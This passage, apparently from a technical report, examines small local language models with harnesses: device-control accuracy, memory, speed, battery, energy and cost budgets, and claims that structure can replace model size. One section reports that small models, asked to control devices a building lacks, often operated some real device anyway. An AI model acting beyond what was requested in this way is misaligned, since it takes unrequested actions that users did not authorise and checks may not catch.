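| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 93% | 99% | 84% | 100% | 95% |

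When Claude Sonnet 5 did everything, controlling devices accounted for 81% of the bill, because each prompt includes the full device list, about 28,000 tokens on average. Gemma 4 12B does nearly as well as Sonnet on those calls. When local models of 4 to 12 billion parameters handled the first three types and Sonnet planned and wrote code, the assistant got 93.9% right and the bill fell by 82%.

The same division works much less well with a small model. If Qwen3.5 2B handled the first three types and Sonnet the other two, the assistant would get about 74% of requests right, based on the table. That closes half the gap between Qwen alone and Sonnet alone, but the assistant would still get about one request in four wrong.

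Kasnesis and colleagues also ran the assistant in one of the two buildings, and a person judged how it handled 46 requests. It handled 40 correctly with hosted models throughout, 39 with hosted models only for planning and code, and 36 with local models throughout. The local models in this test were not the smallest ones.

The small models also failed in ways that a cascade might not detect. When a request named a device that the building didn't have, Gemma 4 E2B operated something anyway 87.2% of the time and Qwen3.5 2B 66.7% of the time. Qwen3.5 0.8B returned an empty list for all 116 device requests, so it made no wrong calls but also did nothing useful. Across all the models, 53 of the 70 wrong calls for missing devices named a real device in the building, so they would have passed any check that the device exists. A harness would have to compare the device in the call with the one in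 the user's request, and escalate or refuse when they don't match.

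## Adding up memory, speed, energy and money

Searches, retries, helper roles and larger models in reserve all use memory, time, battery or money. A developer can estimate most of this use before building anything.

### Does everything fit in memory?

At half a byte each, 2.5 billion parameters take about 1.25 GB. The working data for the context comes on top. For each token, every layer stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, whose dimensions Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Inference at the Edge*, give in full, there are 28 layers and each list has 256 numbers. At two bytes per number, one token takes

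28 layers × 2 lists × 256 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 29 KB

A 4,000-token input then takes 115 MB. The model's full window of 32,768 tokens takes 0.94 GB, more than its 4-bit weights (0.75 GB). Models with many short-range layers, such as LFM3-1.7B, need less memory.

The added structure needs memory too. This budget is for a system with a 6,000-token input, a document search and a separate scorer as small as the smallest one in Liu and colleagues' experiments:

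| Part | Memory |
|---|---|
| Small model, 2.5 billion parameters at 4 bits | 1.25 GB |
| Working data for 6,000 tokens, at 29 KB each | 0.17 GB |
| Index of 10,000 passages, 1,024 numbers each | 0.02 GB |
| Scorer, 1.5 billion parameters at 4 bits | 0.75 GB |
| Total | 2.2 GB |

Actual memory use will be higher. Artificial Analysis measured 2.3 GB for LFM2.5-2.6B, about 1 GB more than its weights, so a total of about 3 GB is a safer guess. That would fit in the roughly 4 GB a model might get on an 8 GB phone, but not on an entry-level phone with 4 GB in total.

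### How fast can it read and write?

To write one token, the processor normally reads every weight from memory, so the memory's bandwidth (the bytes it delivers per second) limits the speed. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) gives a bandwidth of 60 GB per second for the iPhone 16 Pro, so a 1.25 GB model can write at most about 48 tokens per second on that phone (60/1.25).

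Real speeds are usually well below the limit. On the same phone, Tummalapalli and colleagues measured a peak of 40 tokens per second with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, half the limit for its 0.75 GB of weights. Liquid AI's *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B* gives speeds for LFM2.5-2.6B of 30 tokens per second on a phone, 113 on an AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 and 220 on Apple's M5 Max.

Speculative decoding can get past the limit. A tiny extra model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass over its weights. According to LiteRT Community's *gemma-4-E2B-it-litert-lm*, this raised the speed of Gemma 4 E2B (2.3 billion effective parameters, 5.1 billion in total) on a Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra from 51.5 tokens per second to between 66 and 92, depending on the task.

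A model reads a prompt much faster than it writes, since it can process many prompt tokens in one pass over the weights, but long prompts still cause a delay. Google lists 0.3 seconds to the first word for Gemma 4 E2B on the S26 Ultra, which at the listed reading speed is enough for a prompt of about 1,000 tokens. A 6,000-token prompt takes 1.6 seconds on the phone's graphics processor and 11 seconds on its main processor.

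### One request, with and without a harness

Suppose a single call reads 1,000 tokens and writes 150. A harness for the same request has a 6,000-token prompt, with tool descriptions, instructions and documents, and it needs three calls and one retry. It therefore reads 24,000 tokens and writes 600. The speeds below are for Gemma 4 E2B, from Google's *Gemma 4* and, for the Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer, from Google's *Bring state-of-the-art agentic skills to the edge with Gemma 4*:

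| Device | Reads (tokens/s) | Writes (tokens/s) | Single call | Harness | Harness that reuses its prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy S26 Ultra, graphics processor | 3,808 | 52 | 3 s | 18 s | 14 s |
| Galaxy S26 Ultra, main processor | 557 | 47 | 5 s | 56 s | 26 s |
| iPhone 17 Pro, graphics processor | 2,878 | 56 | 3 s | 19 s | 13 s |
| iPhone 17 Pro, main processor | 532 | 25 | 8 s | 69 s | 38 s |
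| Raspberry Pi 5, main processor | 133 | 7.6 | 27 s | 259 s | 135 s |

The harness takes 6 to 11 times as long as the single call. The last column assumes that the software keeps the working data from the first call and that only 500 tokens change in each later call. Reusing that data works only if the changing text comes at the end. If the harness puts the current time on the first line, the model has to process the whole prompt again.

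The estimate leaves out the chain of thought. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each call, the S26 Ultra needs another 77 seconds. According to *EnerInfer* (2026), people read about 4.8 tokens per second on average. All of these devices write a final reply faster than that, so the wait comes from text the user never sees, such as tool calls, reasoning and checks. Voting multiplies that text by three or four even when the model is usually right.

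A 6,000-token prompt is also longer than the 4,000 tokens that Artificial Analysis considers realistic on phones. Halving the prompt would save memory and time.

### Seven harnesses, one task

Ready-made harnesses can use far more than 24,000 tokens. In August 2026, for *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues gave seven coding agents the same job in a private GitHub repository. Each had to find an issue, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit it, open a pull request and count the files in a directory. The researchers then inspected the repository instead of relying on the agents' reports.

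Across five models, the median successful run read 14,660 tokens with the leanest agent, pi, and 288,808 with qwen-code. The amount of text the models wrote varied much less, from 824 to 1,367 tokens.

The smallest model, Qwen3.6-27B with 27 billion parameters, finished the job at least once under every agent, and in 10 of its 12 set-ups. It read 17,416 tokens with an agent called Tau and 2,418,828, or 139 times as many, in one extreme run with OpenAI's Codex. In that run, the model made 108 tool calls, and Codex was connected to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a service publish its tools to any agent. Without MCP, the model's successful runs ranged from 17,416 to 306,490 tokens, a factor of 18. Repeats of an identical set-up typically differed by a factor of 1.5 and at most by 5.4, so the 18-fold gap is probably not just variation between runs.

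Agents send much of the same input with every request. GitHub's MCP server offers 44 tools, and four of the five agents that support MCP send all 44 descriptions each time. Claude Code also has 27 built-in tools, and its input starts at around 22,000 tokens before the task is added. That much input would be unusable for a small model on a phone. The fifth agent, Hermes, fetches descriptions only when the model requests them, and its median MCP run used about a third as many input tokens as the others' did. Because only one agent works this way, it is unclear how much of the saving comes from that feature.

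Failed runs cost more than successful ones because they read about twice as many tokens. A step limit therefore saves more than one might expect, because it cuts off the runs least likely to succeed.

On the S26 Ultra, Gemma 4 E2B would take under 5 seconds to read 17,416 tokens and more than 10 minutes to read 2.4 million. This study included no models under 3 billion parameters, and a smaller model might need more calls.

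### Heat and battery

Phones have no fans, so they slow the processor down when it gets hot. Tummalapalli and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 1.5B write the same long essay 20 times in a row, with a one-second pause between runs:

| Device | Peak speed (tokens/s) | Sustained speed (tokens/s) | Battery used | Battery per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 40.5 | 23.7 | 5% | 0.31% |
| Galaxy S24 Ultra | 12.2 | 10.4 | 7% | 0.54% |
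| Laptop with Nvidia RTX 4050 | 139 | 132 | 12% | 0.34% |

The iPhone lost more than a third of its speed in about two minutes. A similar drop on the S26 Ultra would increase the writing time in the harness example from 12 to 20 seconds. The Galaxy slowed down less, but only because the researchers had kept the screen off and set the software to read prompts in small blocks. With small blocks, it took 91 seconds to read a 258-token prompt. Developers should therefore time the whole request on the device, after at least ten minutes of continuous use.

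At the iPhone's rate, the 600 tokens of the harness example would use about 0.2% of the battery, and 50 such requests a day would use 9%. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each call, 50 requests would use about 70%. These figures leave out most of the energy used to process input, and the phone's battery gauge is coarse.

Battery use was heavier in *MNN-AECS* (2025). Twenty conversations used 6% to 25% of a phone's battery in under 15 minutes, and processors got as hot as 80°C.

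For jobs that run all day, a slow, cool chip may be the better choice. Tummalapalli and colleagues also tested a Raspberry Pi 5 with an added AI accelerator. This setup generated only 6.9 tokens per second, but it used less than 2 watts and never slowed down. A 500-token reply would take over a minute, which is acceptable for sorting mail overnight.

### Energy per answer

Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability Is Not Linear*, measured eight models on a Galaxy S25 Ultra. Writing a summary of up to 100 tokens took about 50 joules with Qwen2-0.5B and over 300 with Gemma 2 9B. A large phone battery holds roughly 70,000 joules, so Gemma used about 0.4% of a charge per summary. They judged models of up to about 3 billion parameters fast enough for interactive use, but the smallest wrote noticeably worse summaries. A mixture of experts with 6.9 billion parameters, about 1 billion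 of them active, used about as much energy as a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Switching between two 4-bit formats saved memory but no energy.

Energy figures from different studies are hard to compare. Ehsani and colleagues' 0.5B model used about 0.5 joules per written token, while Tummalapalli and colleagues' 1.5B model used 0.15 on an older phone. One group used the main processor and the other the graphics processor, and the 0.5 figure also includes the energy used to read the prompt.

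A cheap answer is no bargain if it is wrong, so it makes sense to divide the energy per question by the share of right answers. Doing that with the measurements in *Intelligence per Watt* gives:

| Model and hardware | Right answers | Joules per question | Joules per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B at 16 bits, iPhone 16 Pro | 42.5% | 1,110 | 2,610 |
| Qwen3-4B at 4 bits, iPhone 16 Pro | 38.0% | 350 | 920 |
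| Qwen3-4B at 4 bits, workstation graphics card | 44.5% | 550 | 1,240 |
| Qwen3-8B, data-centre chip, one question at a time | 57.5% | 6,450 | 11,200 |
| Qwen3-8B, data-centre chip, 64 questions at a time | 57.5% | 550 | 950 |

The phone uses less energy per right answer than the workstation card, although it takes 37 seconds per question instead of 2.5. The data-centre chip uses about as much energy per right answer as the phone when it processes 64 questions at once, because one pass over the weights then serves all of them. It also runs a model twice the size that is right far more often. The phone and data-centre rows come from separate experiments, perhaps with answers of different lengths, so the comparison between them is approximate.

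The paper's best-known result is that local models can handle 88.7% of everyday chat and reasoning questions. That figure assumes the best model is always chosen for each question from more than 20, with up to 20 billion active parameters each. Qwen3-4B alone handled about half. A simulated router that sent easier questions to an Apple desktop used 64% less energy than sending everything to a 235-billion-parameter model in the cloud. The paper attributes the saving mainly to the smaller models, not the desktop's hardware. Running the same small models in a data centre would probably save even more.

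Local hardware was less energy-efficient on longer jobs. On GAIA's multi-step questions, Qwen3-30B used about 3,300 joules per question on an Apple desktop and 1,000 on a server. Ehsani and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a phone usually uses less battery energy to fetch an answer from a server than to generate it on the device.

### Cloud fees and hardware

Alier Forment and colleagues priced their runs at public list rates. Their cheapest hosted model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cost about 10 cents per million tokens read, and Claude Sonnet 5 cost about $2. The 24,600 tokens of the harness example would cost about a quarter of a cent with Luna or 5 cents with Sonnet. A million such requests a day would cost roughly $2,600 or $50,000 a day, and running the model on users' phones would remove that bill. But a larger model may not need the harness. A million single calls to Luna, at 1,000 tokens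 in and 150 out, would probably cost a few hundred dollars.

OpenJarvis, a framework for personal assistants that run on the user's own hardware, needed a large local model to come close to a cloud model's accuracy at about 1/800 of the fees. *Personal AI, On Personal Devices* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best local model, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 80.3% over eight benchmarks, against 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Qwen3.5-122B has 122 billion parameters, about 10 billion of them active, and ran on machines such as a Mac Studio with 128 GB of memory, which cost $3,499. The smallest models tested had about 4 billion parameters (effective parameters for Gemma 4 E4B). Gemma 4 E4B did best of these but averaged 63.2%, even after an automatic search that could also retrain it.

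Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $0.009 per question, so the Mac Studio would pay for itself after about 390,000 questions, or more than ten years at 100 a day. A long question (32,000 tokens in, 4,000 out) used about 10,800 joules, or 0.003 kWh, on the Mac Studio. At 20 cents per kWh, that electricity costs $0.0006, about 50 times the local fee of $0.00001. Shorter questions cost less, but with electricity included, the local advantage in running costs is probably closer to a factor of 15 than 800.

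The costs look better for a small model on a phone, because the user has already bought the phone. The developer still has to pay to build the harness. In the OpenJarvis experiments, an automatic search for a better set-up cost a median of $15.60 per benchmark. A developer would recover that after about 1,700 questions that would otherwise have been sent to Claude Opus 4.6.

### When price does not decide

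Some jobs have to run without a network, for example on a ship or in a cellar. The developer then has to choose the best model that fits on the device, or give up on automating the job if none passes the test.

Privacy can also rule out the cloud if a law or contract forbids sending the data to another company. The model then has to run on local hardware, which doesn't have to be a phone. According to the OpenJarvis measurements, a $949 graphics card runs Gemma 4 26B at about 100 tokens per second, so a company could keep its travel forms in-house and still use a model ten times the size. If the data must not leave the phone, a small model is the only choice, and the rest of the system has to keep the data there too. For example, a web search reveals the query to the search company, and a cascade sends the document to the cloud whenever it escalates.

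A small model on a phone is faster than a cloud model only when the request is short. Sorting a message into one of five folders takes a 300-token prompt and a few tokens of output. The S26 Ultra can do this in well under half a second, without depending on the connection. With four calls and a 6,000-token prompt, the same phone takes 14 to 18 seconds, and a cloud model that needs only one call will usually be faster.

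## Judging a claim that structure has replaced size

When price, privacy or a missing network pushes a developer towards a small model, some paper or product page will usually claim that a good harness makes up for the model's size. The best general argument for such claims has four premises:

1. A fixed model with external memory can, in principle, compute anything a computer can.
2. Much of the difficulty of a routine job is the same in every case, so someone can solve it once and store the solution.
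3. Every step that remains is easy enough for the small model.
4. The added structure costs less than a larger model would.

Researchers have proved versions of the claim that a small model with outside structure can compute anything, but this has almost no bearing on whether a system works. The other premises are true of only some jobs.

### What a fixed model can compute in principle

A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, with a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can run any program if it has enough tape and time. A language model on its own can't, because it takes in a limited amount of text and keeps nothing between calls.

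Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, got around that limit by connecting a memory to Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, without changing its weights. In each cycle, a program fetches a prompt from memory and fills in the symbol under the head. The model replies with the symbol to store, the direction to move the head and the next prompt to fetch, and a simple text-matching program carries out these steps. The universal machine Schuurmans chose has so few rules that the model receives only 29 different prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29 with randomness turned off, and every reply was right. Because the model then always gives the same reply to the same prompt, the loop makes no mistakes however long it runs.

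A travel assistant can't be guaranteed to handle every prompt correctly, because each form produces a new prompt and nobody can test them all in advance. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes 1,000 steps without an error only 37% of the time. Schuurmans also calls the model's behaviour brittle. The model couldn't reliably follow if-then-else rules, and the method failed with some other large models.

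Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Ask, and it shall be given* that a single Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can run any program written into its prompt. They set its weights by hand and assume exact arithmetic. Someone still has to work out the method and write the program. In their construction, a program that takes a million steps on a Turing machine could take 20 million tokens, before constant factors, or more than four days at 50 tokens per second.

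Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, point out that any system able to run Python code is universal, whatever model it contains. Proving that a system is universal therefore doesn't show whether its model is useful. They also object that proofs like Qiu's let the context window and numerical precision grow with the input, which they don't do in a deployed model.

How a harness manages text affects what the system can compute. A harness that replaces old text with a summary whenever the window fills up has a fixed amount of memory in total, so the system can't check whether two lists are identical when the lists can be arbitrarily long. A harness that keeps the text in a queue and works through it piece by piece can. If the assistant has to compare two long expense lists, the harness should store the lists themselves, not summaries of them. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally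 Universal* (2024) shows that the queue design becomes universal if the model can add two tokens per step instead of one.

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, compared two ways of using a model to evaluate 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. In the first, the model received the whole expression and could write out its reasoning. In the second, one call picked the next operator, another calculated the result, and ordinary code put the result back into the expression. At 30 operators, the second method was ahead by 23 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for the larger GLM-4.5-Air. On short expressions it did no better and sometimes did worse, because each extra call is another chance to fail.

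The structure cut GLM-4.5-Air's mathematical errors from 341 to 126 but increased its cut-off or badly formatted replies from 11 to 90, and a calculator would have avoided both kinds of error.

### Which difficulties can be solved once

Routine jobs do contain a lot of shared difficulty, as Yang and colleagues' results on repetitive business tasks suggest.

Some parts of a harness carry over to other models better than others. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding harnesses and describes a system that improved its own harness. The system started with only a command line and reached 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The finished harness also worked with models from other families. Its tools, its memory and the code between model and tools produced the gain, while the system prompt alone did not.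 This is probably because tools suit the task, whereas prompts often correct the habits of one model.

An average can hide poor results on unusual cases. Suppose 85% of travel forms are ordinary, and the small system passes 98% of those but only 40% of the rest. It passes 89% overall. If a frontier model passes 95% of both kinds, its entire lead comes from the unusual forms. If code could recognise those forms and send them to the frontier model, the combined system would pass nearly 98%.

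### Whether the remaining steps are easy enough

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA, 2025) argues that small models are powerful enough for most language work inside agents, suit it better than large models do, and cost less. The paper calls a model small if it runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 meant most models under 10 billion parameters.

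Proponents of small models argue that an agent's prompts restrict a general model to a narrow set of skills, so most of its abilities go unused. They add that the programs reading the model's output need the same format every time, and that a small model can be cheaply trained further to produce it. They would still use a large model for open conversation and general reasoning.

*NVIDIA Likes Small Language Models* reports that the paper's appendix estimates specialised small models could take over 40% to 70% of the model calls in three open-source agents. In a talk reproduced in Arize's *NVIDIA’s Peter Belcak Distills Why Small Language Models are the Future*, Belcak describes the paper as a position piece that collects existing evidence and adds no new benchmark. A share of calls also differs from a share of finished tasks. Suppose an agent makes ten calls, a large model gets each one right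 99% of the time, and a small model takes over seven of them at 95%. The agent then finishes 68% of its tasks without an error, down from 90%.

The most common objection that Belcak and colleagues list is that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation. They reply that the studies behind this compare models with the same architecture, that developers can fine-tune a small model for its task, and that a small model can use more computation per answer. They add that agents break problems into steps too simple to need deep understanding. The reply about fine-tuning doesn't apply when the weights are fixed. Extra computation helps with reasoning but doesn't supply missing facts. The reply about simple steps assumes that someone has found a good way to split the problem, and small models did badly at that kind of planning on AgentFloor.

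They also accept the objection that cloud providers can run one busy large model more cheaply than a developer can run several specialised ones that sit idle much of the time, though they expect falling set-up costs to weaken it. They concede that the industry's head start with large models could keep those models dominant regardless of merit, but they think the advantages of small models can overcome it.

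"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" invited critiques and promised to publish them all. NVIDIA's correspondence page has one letter, sent by Alexei Novikov in July 2025, and a note about a backlog. Novikov supports the paper but says it leaves out the objection that reasoning models will replace carefully arranged agent workflows altogether, as some people now expect. Belcak agrees that some argue this and answers that small models can reason too, within specialised tasks. Novikov also notes that many banks can't send customer data to an outside provider, which favours small models.

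Supporters have since made the case in weaker and stronger forms. In a later post, NVIDIA reserves large models for situations that need their general abilities. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (Sharma and Mehta, 2025) argues for small models as the default but lists exceptions, including repairs across large code bases, safety-critical judgement in unfamiliar conditions, and knowledge questions that retrieval can't answer.

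### Whether structure is cheaper than size

Belcak and colleagues estimate that serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. In the earlier cost example, the harness read 24 times as many tokens as a single call. If the large model can do the job in one call, those extra tokens can cancel the whole saving. If both models need the same harness, the small one keeps its cost advantage.

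Sharma and Mehta claim that small models cost 10 to 100 times less per token. But they introduce their table comparing set-ups by calling its values representative and telling readers to "fill with your measurements", so the table can't serve as evidence.

A model with cheaper tokens can cost more per right answer. On the easier questions in Starace's GAIA study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $0.44 per right answer in a basic harness, while Claude Opus 4.7, whose tokens cost more, cost $0.24. Sonnet used more tokens and got fewer questions right. Starace calculated these figures from logged tokens and list prices, so actual bills may differ.

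### Whether the large model got the same help

Starace's study is also the best evidence of how much an unequal comparison can distort a result. Starace published the hypotheses and the plan before running anything, then tested five large models on 139 GAIA questions at two levels of difficulty, with three attempts each. There were three harnesses: a simple loop of thinking and acting, a planner that works with an actor and a rater, and a planner that writes a full plan before a fresh call carries it out. The table gives the difference between each model's best and worst harness, leaving out runs that hit a software fault at Anthropic:

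| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 points | 6 points |

Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness. Among the Anthropic models, this held only on the easier questions. On the harder ones, Opus rose from 56% in the simple loop to 84% with the planner, actor and rater, but it gained only 2 points more than Haiku did. The study is therefore good evidence that strong models still benefit from structure, but weak evidence that they benefit more than weaker models do.

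The 28-point difference for Opus may come partly from the tools, because the simple loop had a web browser instead of the other harnesses' search tool, and it had no text editor. The figure also leaves out faulty runs, and counting them as wrong answers halves it to 14 points. Reasoning modes were off for every model, and turning them on might change the result.

A small system that scores 65% beats Opus at 56% but loses to Opus at 70%, so a 14-point difference in Opus's score can reverse the comparison. In a fair test, the large model gets the same tools, number of attempts and tuning budget as the small system. Yang and colleagues, for example, ran Gemini 3.1 Pro only in the original harness, so they may overstate how much of the gap they closed.

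### Who wrote the structure

Some of a small system's performance may be imported capacity, meaning that it comes from the people or larger models that built the structure around it. People supplied the strategy for MAKER's million moves, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote Yang and colleagues' harnesses. In MinionS, GPT-4o plans the work for every question. In the talk, Belcak advises letting a large model map the task first and then having small models take over parts of it. The paper suggests training the small models on 10,000 to 100,000 logged calls, in some cases to imitate the large model.

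It is legitimate to import capacity from outside the small model, since all useful software contains the work of its authors. But the timing matters, because a harness that a frontier model wrote once can run offline for years, while one that calls a frontier model on every request needs a network, a budget and permission to send data.

When a stronger model has written a small model's harness, a developer can estimate how much of the gain came from the stronger model by having the small model write its own harness with the same budget. Lbath and colleagues compared a harness that Gemma 4 31B wrote for itself with one that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote for it, and found that about four-fifths of the gain depended on having the stronger model write the harness.

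An imported solution may also stop working when the job changes. A random split of the test cases won't reveal this, because the same kinds of case end up on both sides, so the developer should hold out whole kinds of case. If the harness was tuned on conferences and client visits, the final test should include group travel and relocations. Changing a rule is another good test. If the company raises the signature limit to 3,000 euros, a good harness needs one new number, while a harness with the old limit written into several prompts will need another round of tuning.

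### Whether better models make structure unnecessary

A developer might reasonably wait instead, expecting next year's small model to do the job without outside structure. How long that takes depends on the skill. Belcak and colleagues cite a finding that SmolLM2, at up to 1.7 billion parameters, matches 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier on language understanding, tool calls and following instructions. The largest models of that time had more than 70 billion parameters, so SmolLM2 was probably more than two years behind the frontier.

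At the rate Li found on GPQA Diamond, about 2 points a month, VibeThinker-3B would close its 22-point gap with Gemini 3 Pro in about 11 months. On obscure facts, progress was so slow that matching a model ten times the size through better training alone would take about ten years. Both estimates are rough and assume that average rates continue, which they may not.

Structure that compensates for weak reasoning may be out of date within a year or two. A search tool will stay useful for much longer, because general progress won't put a company's own travel policy into a model's weights. A rule that blocks unsigned approvals is worth having with any model.

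Coding agents show that a strong model can need little structure. Barbaste and colleagues describe mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines whose scores on SWE-bench Verified are in the same range as those of harnesses a thousand times its size. The scores are self-reported and come from different models, so they don't show that the harnesses are equally good. The larger ones also add safety limits, error recovery and cost control, which a test of finished repairs doesn't measure.

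Whenever a better small model comes out, the developer can run it on the test forms without the harness, then with the old harness, switching off one part at a time. Parts that no longer raise the score only use up memory and time. The developer also needs to test the latest frontier model, because matching an older one doesn't show that the small model matches the new one.

### A checklist, applied to one claim

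*Beyond Leaderboards* (Skurikhin, Taylor and DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that a group of small models outperforms a single large one on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that code can check, such as a word limit or a required phrase. Two cheap models each write an answer, and the benchmark's own checker tests both. If neither passes, one of the models turns the list of violations into advice, and both try again, up to twice. The best group satisfied every instruction on 97.34% of prompts, compared with 91.53% for GPT-5.4.

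| Question | Answer for this claim |
|---|---|
| How large are the models that run? | Unknown. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite are cloud models of unpublished size. |
| Is the large model current? | No. GPT-5.5 was available before the paper came out. |
| Did the large model get the same help? | No. It answered once, without the checker. |
| Who wrote the structure? | People wrote the checker, which also grades the final answers. |
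| Do new kinds of cases pass? | Untested. The method needs code that can check every instruction. |
| Is the difference larger than chance? | Yes. It amounts to about 31 prompts, averaged over five runs. |
| Does the cost include the structure? | Yes. The best group still cost less per prompt than GPT-5.4. |

The most serious problem is that only the small model had the checker and two more attempts. If GPT-5.4 had them too, it would need to repair only 44% of its remaining failures on each extra attempt to reach the same 97.34%. It would retry only the prompts it had failed, so this would add about 13% to its number of calls.

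Skurikhin and colleagues argue that the group doesn't succeed by lucky sampling, because it uses more tokens for judging and feedback (45% to 47%) than for extra answers (25% to 31%). But those shares don't show which part raised the score. To find out, they would have to rerun the group with the same number of attempts but no advice. The result is good evidence that a reliable checker and a few retries can lift cheap models above one attempt by a more expensive model. It doesn't show that the cheap models would stay ahead if the expensive model had the checker too, or that a model small enough for a phone could do the same.
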